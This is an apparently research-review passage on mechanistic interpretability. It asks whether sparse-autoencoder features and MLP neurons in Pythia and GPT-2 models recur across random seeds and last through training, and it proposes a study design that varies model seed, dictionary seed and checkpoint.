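κ measures agreement beyond chance, so it is 0.7 if two models choose the same answer 77.5% of the time and would do so 25% of the time by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. A run's agreement with its own final answers had reached only about 0.5 by step 1,000 and didn't rise further until after step 10,000.

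At step 1,000, the models agreed more with each other than with their own final versions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models start by choosing the same wrong default answer. That would make sense if they were still relying mostly on token frequencies, which are nearly the same for every seed. This evidence concerns answers rather than features, but it shows that a behavior can recur in every run without lasting through training.

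Runs can also reach similar results in different ways. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how four models with different seeds respond to patterns of tokens. The maps had the same overall shape, including a cluster that the paper calls the spacing fin. As the fin developed, tokens broke away from the main body of the map in two of the runs but not in the other two.

### The same timing in other runs

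Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders with 24,576 features on layer 6 of two more Pythia-160M runs and one Stanford GPT-2 run. In both Pythia runs, the norms of the initialisation features changed as they had in the original model, and emergent features began to rise around step 1,000. The GPT-2 run also had token-level initialisation features and more complex emergent ones. In all three runs, a few features again had a large effect on subject-verb agreement.

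This is good evidence that the two groups aren't specific to one model seed. But Ge and colleagues didn't match individual features between runs, so features could emerge at the same rate throughout training in each run without any of them being the same.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives an example of this with dictionary seeds, using SAEs trained on language models before and after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between two SAEs trained on the same model, yet this match rate changed with pruning in nearly the same way for every pair of dictionary seeds.

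The shared timing may also come from the training settings, since all the Pythia-160M runs use the same learning-rate warm-up. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted probes for tasks such as identifying parts of speech, and measured how far the probes' directions turned between checkpoints. The turning peaked at around step 2,000 and then declined, roughly following the learning rate. The statistics of the weights also first changed state at step 2,000 in every Pythia-160M run.

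In the small models in *Learning to Read Out*, changing the readout's learning rate was enough to change when its features peaked. Researchers could test whether learning-rate warm-up causes features to emerge around step 1,000 by training several seeds with different warm-up lengths. If the features still appeared around that step, the warm-up would be an unlikely cause.

Stecher and colleagues don't say whether their seed replication retrained the language models or only the SAEs, so it may not involve other model seeds. Retraining only the SAEs seems more likely, because the paper describes just the two original Pythia models and doesn't cite PolyPythias, the obvious source of Pythia models retrained from other seeds.

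In the replication, the researchers compared only the number of carriers (long-lived features), how many were broad from the start and, for Pythia-410M, the effect of deleting them. The results therefore don't show that the same carriers recur, even if the language models changed along with the SAEs. If only the SAEs changed, the replication is a check on dictionary noise and provides no evidence about other model seeds.

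### Neurons that recur across seeds

More direct evidence comes from individual neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, recorded the activations of MLP neurons on 100 million tokens in GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. They measured how well each neuron in one model matched neurons in the other four using

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with any neuron − best correlation with any rotated neuron)

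The "rotated neurons" are random mixtures of the neurons in one layer of the other model. Subtracting the best correlation with a rotated neuron removes any similarity that doesn't depend on individual neurons. For example, if a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 and its best rotated match has a correlation of 0.2, its excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5.

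Only about 1.2% of neurons passed in GPT-2 Medium, 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. These figures don't measure how many dictionary features recur, because a neuron can be universal only if each model represents the same pattern with a single neuron. If one model spreads its plural-noun feature over 50 neurons and another over 60, the feature recurs, but there may be no matching neurons.

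Neurons that matched well in one other model usually matched about as well in all four. The gap between a neuron's best and worst match averaged only 0.05, or 0.11 for universal neurons. This suggests that a shared cause produces them, rather than luck in one pair of runs. Many universal neurons respond to single tokens, mostly in the first two layers, and 18 of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to them. Others respond to the previous token, grammatical forms or topics such as medicine, so recurrence is not limited to the simplest patterns.

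In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) asked when such neurons appear and whether they last. They repeated the measurement on 5 million tokens at three checkpoints of five GPT-2 Small runs.

| Training step | Neurons with an excess above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

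Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but their first checkpoint is already a quarter of the way through training. By then, with a cut-off of 0.5, the share of universal neurons had reached 83% of its value at step 300,000. The rise could have happened at step 1,000 or at step 90,000. The Stanford runs have hundreds of earlier checkpoints, so researchers could easily date the rise more precisely.

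More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, compared with about 6% if universality were reassigned at random. Persistence was highest in the last two layers, at over 90%, and lower in layers 2 to 5. The shares in the table and a persistence of at least 80% imply that between 15% and 32% of the universal neurons at step 200,000 weren't universal at step 100,000. Runs can therefore become more alike well after the first 1% of training.

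This doesn't establish that universal neurons are more stable than other neurons, because Nandan and colleagues give no persistence figure for the others. A neuron could also start responding to something else and still count as universal, because it now matches a different neuron in the other runs. Both gaps would be easy to fill. A neuron keeps its position in the network throughout a run, so researchers could correlate each neuron's activations with its own later activations, then compare universal neurons with the rest.

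They also report that deleting all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while deleting all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 Small would make nearly the same predictions without about 95% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. They call the non-universal neurons controls in the methods section, so they may have deleted only a sample of them.

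In the code model that Wilam studied, the neurons that respond most to each element of Python kept changing throughout training. Wilam sees no conflict with Nandan and colleagues' result, because the two studies followed different things. A few universal neurons can stay in place while most of the 7,373 neurons in one of Wilam's sets come and go. Wilam also describes a 2026 study of subject-verb agreement by Yao and colleagues, which included ten seeds of Pythia-410M. Accuracy settled by step 2,000, but the attention heads responsible kept changing in every seed.

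### Are frequent features both stable and universal?

Features that form early and fire on many kinds of input may both last longer through training and recur more often across seeds. This hypothesis is plausible because such features receive gradients from much of the text, whatever the seed.

Two results on feature stability give some support to the idea that lasting features also recur across model seeds, although neither measures that recurrence. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found that 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that recur across dictionary seeds fire more than twice as often as those that don't.

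Among neurons, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are active less often than others in the same layer. The most frequently active neurons, which are mostly in the first quarter of the network, are rarely universal. This may be because a neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns is active often but matches a neuron in another model only if that model happened to combine the same patterns. Dictionaries are meant to separate such mixtures, so the result may not hold for features. Wilam found almost no relation between how common a Python element is and how many of its neurons carry over from one checkpoint to the next (median rank correlation −0.07).

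Both measures may also simply favour frequent features. In a hypothetical example, half of all features are frequent and half are rare. Every feature has a 50% chance of lasting and, independently, a 50% chance of recurring. But matching succeeds for 90% of the frequent features that last or recur, and for only 10% of the rare ones.

| Features | Seem to last | Seem to recur, among those that seem to last | Seem to recur, among the rest |
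|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Rare | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All together | 25% | 41% | 20% |

When we pool all the features, those that seem to last through training are twice as likely as the others to recur in runs from other random seeds. This difference comes entirely from how easy the features are to match, and it disappears when we compare features that fire equally often.

Besides frequency, crowding by neighbouring features could cause this. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relates a feature's stability across dictionary seeds to how crowded its neighbourhood is, so researchers should also compare features with similar numbers of close neighbours.

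The model's neurons may be another cause of stability across dictionary seeds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. For most training settings, over half of the features shared between dictionary seeds corresponded to single neurons of the language model. Dictionaries trained from different seeds all recover these neurons because the neurons are fixed parts of the model. But Gurnee and colleagues found that few neurons recur when the model is retrained. Although the two studies used different models, together they suggest that a feature can appear in every dictionary for one run and still be missing from other runs.

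### Existing comparisons across models

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that matches SAE or crosscoder features across both the seeds and the checkpoints of PolyPythias. Comparing decoder directions wouldn't work without first aligning the models, because nothing makes independently trained models use the same direction for the same feature. Researchers would have to match features by their activations on the same text, as Gurnee and colleagues did for neurons.

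*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares the overall geometry of two dictionaries instead of individual features. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds on the same one-layer model scored 0.92 on its similarity measure, where identical spaces score 1. Two dictionaries can score high on this measure even when many of their individual features don't match.

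Two newer methods number features the same way across models. *SharedSAE* (2026) adds a new model to a frozen dictionary by training only that model's encoder, decoder and biases. On four models left out of the original training, it explained 75% to 79% of the variance. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps several models' activations into one shared space and trains a single SAE there, with 32 active features per token. Any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, an overlap of about 0.6 when the number of shared features is divided by the number active in either model.

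Either method could follow features across PolyPythias runs, but both studies used finished models from different families. Training the models to fit a common space may also create some of the agreement. Adding a network with random weights and counting the features it seems to share would be a useful control.

### A study that varies all three factors

Researchers could distinguish features that last within a run from features that recur across runs by training several SAEs at each checkpoint of several runs. Pythia-160M would be a better choice than Pythia-410M, because two of the ten Pythia-410M runs had sudden rises in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. With eight runs, eight checkpoints and three SAE seeds, researchers would have to train 192 SAEs for one middle layer.

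Every SAE would need the same amount of training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that the overlap between dictionary seeds kept rising with training, reaching about 20% after 200 million activations with a strict cosine cut-off of 0.9. Every SAE would also need the same text in the same order, so that no comparison has an advantage. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* notes that a shared order probably makes dictionaries easier to match.

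They would then use one matching rule for all pairs of dictionaries. The percentages here are invented:

| What differs between the two dictionaries | Features that match |
|---|---|
| Dictionary seed | 80% |
| Dictionary seed and checkpoint | 60% |
| Dictionary seed and model seed | 32% |
| All three | between 24% and 32% |

Dividing the second and third rows by the rerun baseline in the first gives an estimate that 75% of features last between the two checkpoints and 40% recur in another run.

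The last row tests whether features that last are also more likely to recur. If lasting and recurring are unrelated, the expected match rate is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.40, or 24%. If every feature that recurs also lasts, it is 0.80 × 0.40, or 32%. This calculation leaves out features that the second run learns between the two checkpoints, which would also raise the rate. Researchers would therefore need to check whether each match in the second run was already present at the earlier checkpoint.

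They should repeat the calculation separately for groups of features that fire about equally often, and start from features that all three dictionaries found at the first checkpoint. A feature that one dictionary learned badly would match neither later checkpoints nor other runs, which would create a false link between lasting and recurring. Including step 0 would identify features present at initialisation, so that token detectors in random networks aren't counted as learned features that recur.

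Eight runs form 28 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each run appears in seven of them. Researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs rather than pairs or individual features.

In PolyPythias, changing the seed changes both the starting weights and the batches of text. Researchers could separate the two effects by training one group of small models with the same starting weights but the text in different orders, and a second group with the text in the same order but different starting weights. If lasting features recurred in the first group but not in the second, those features would depend on the starting weights.
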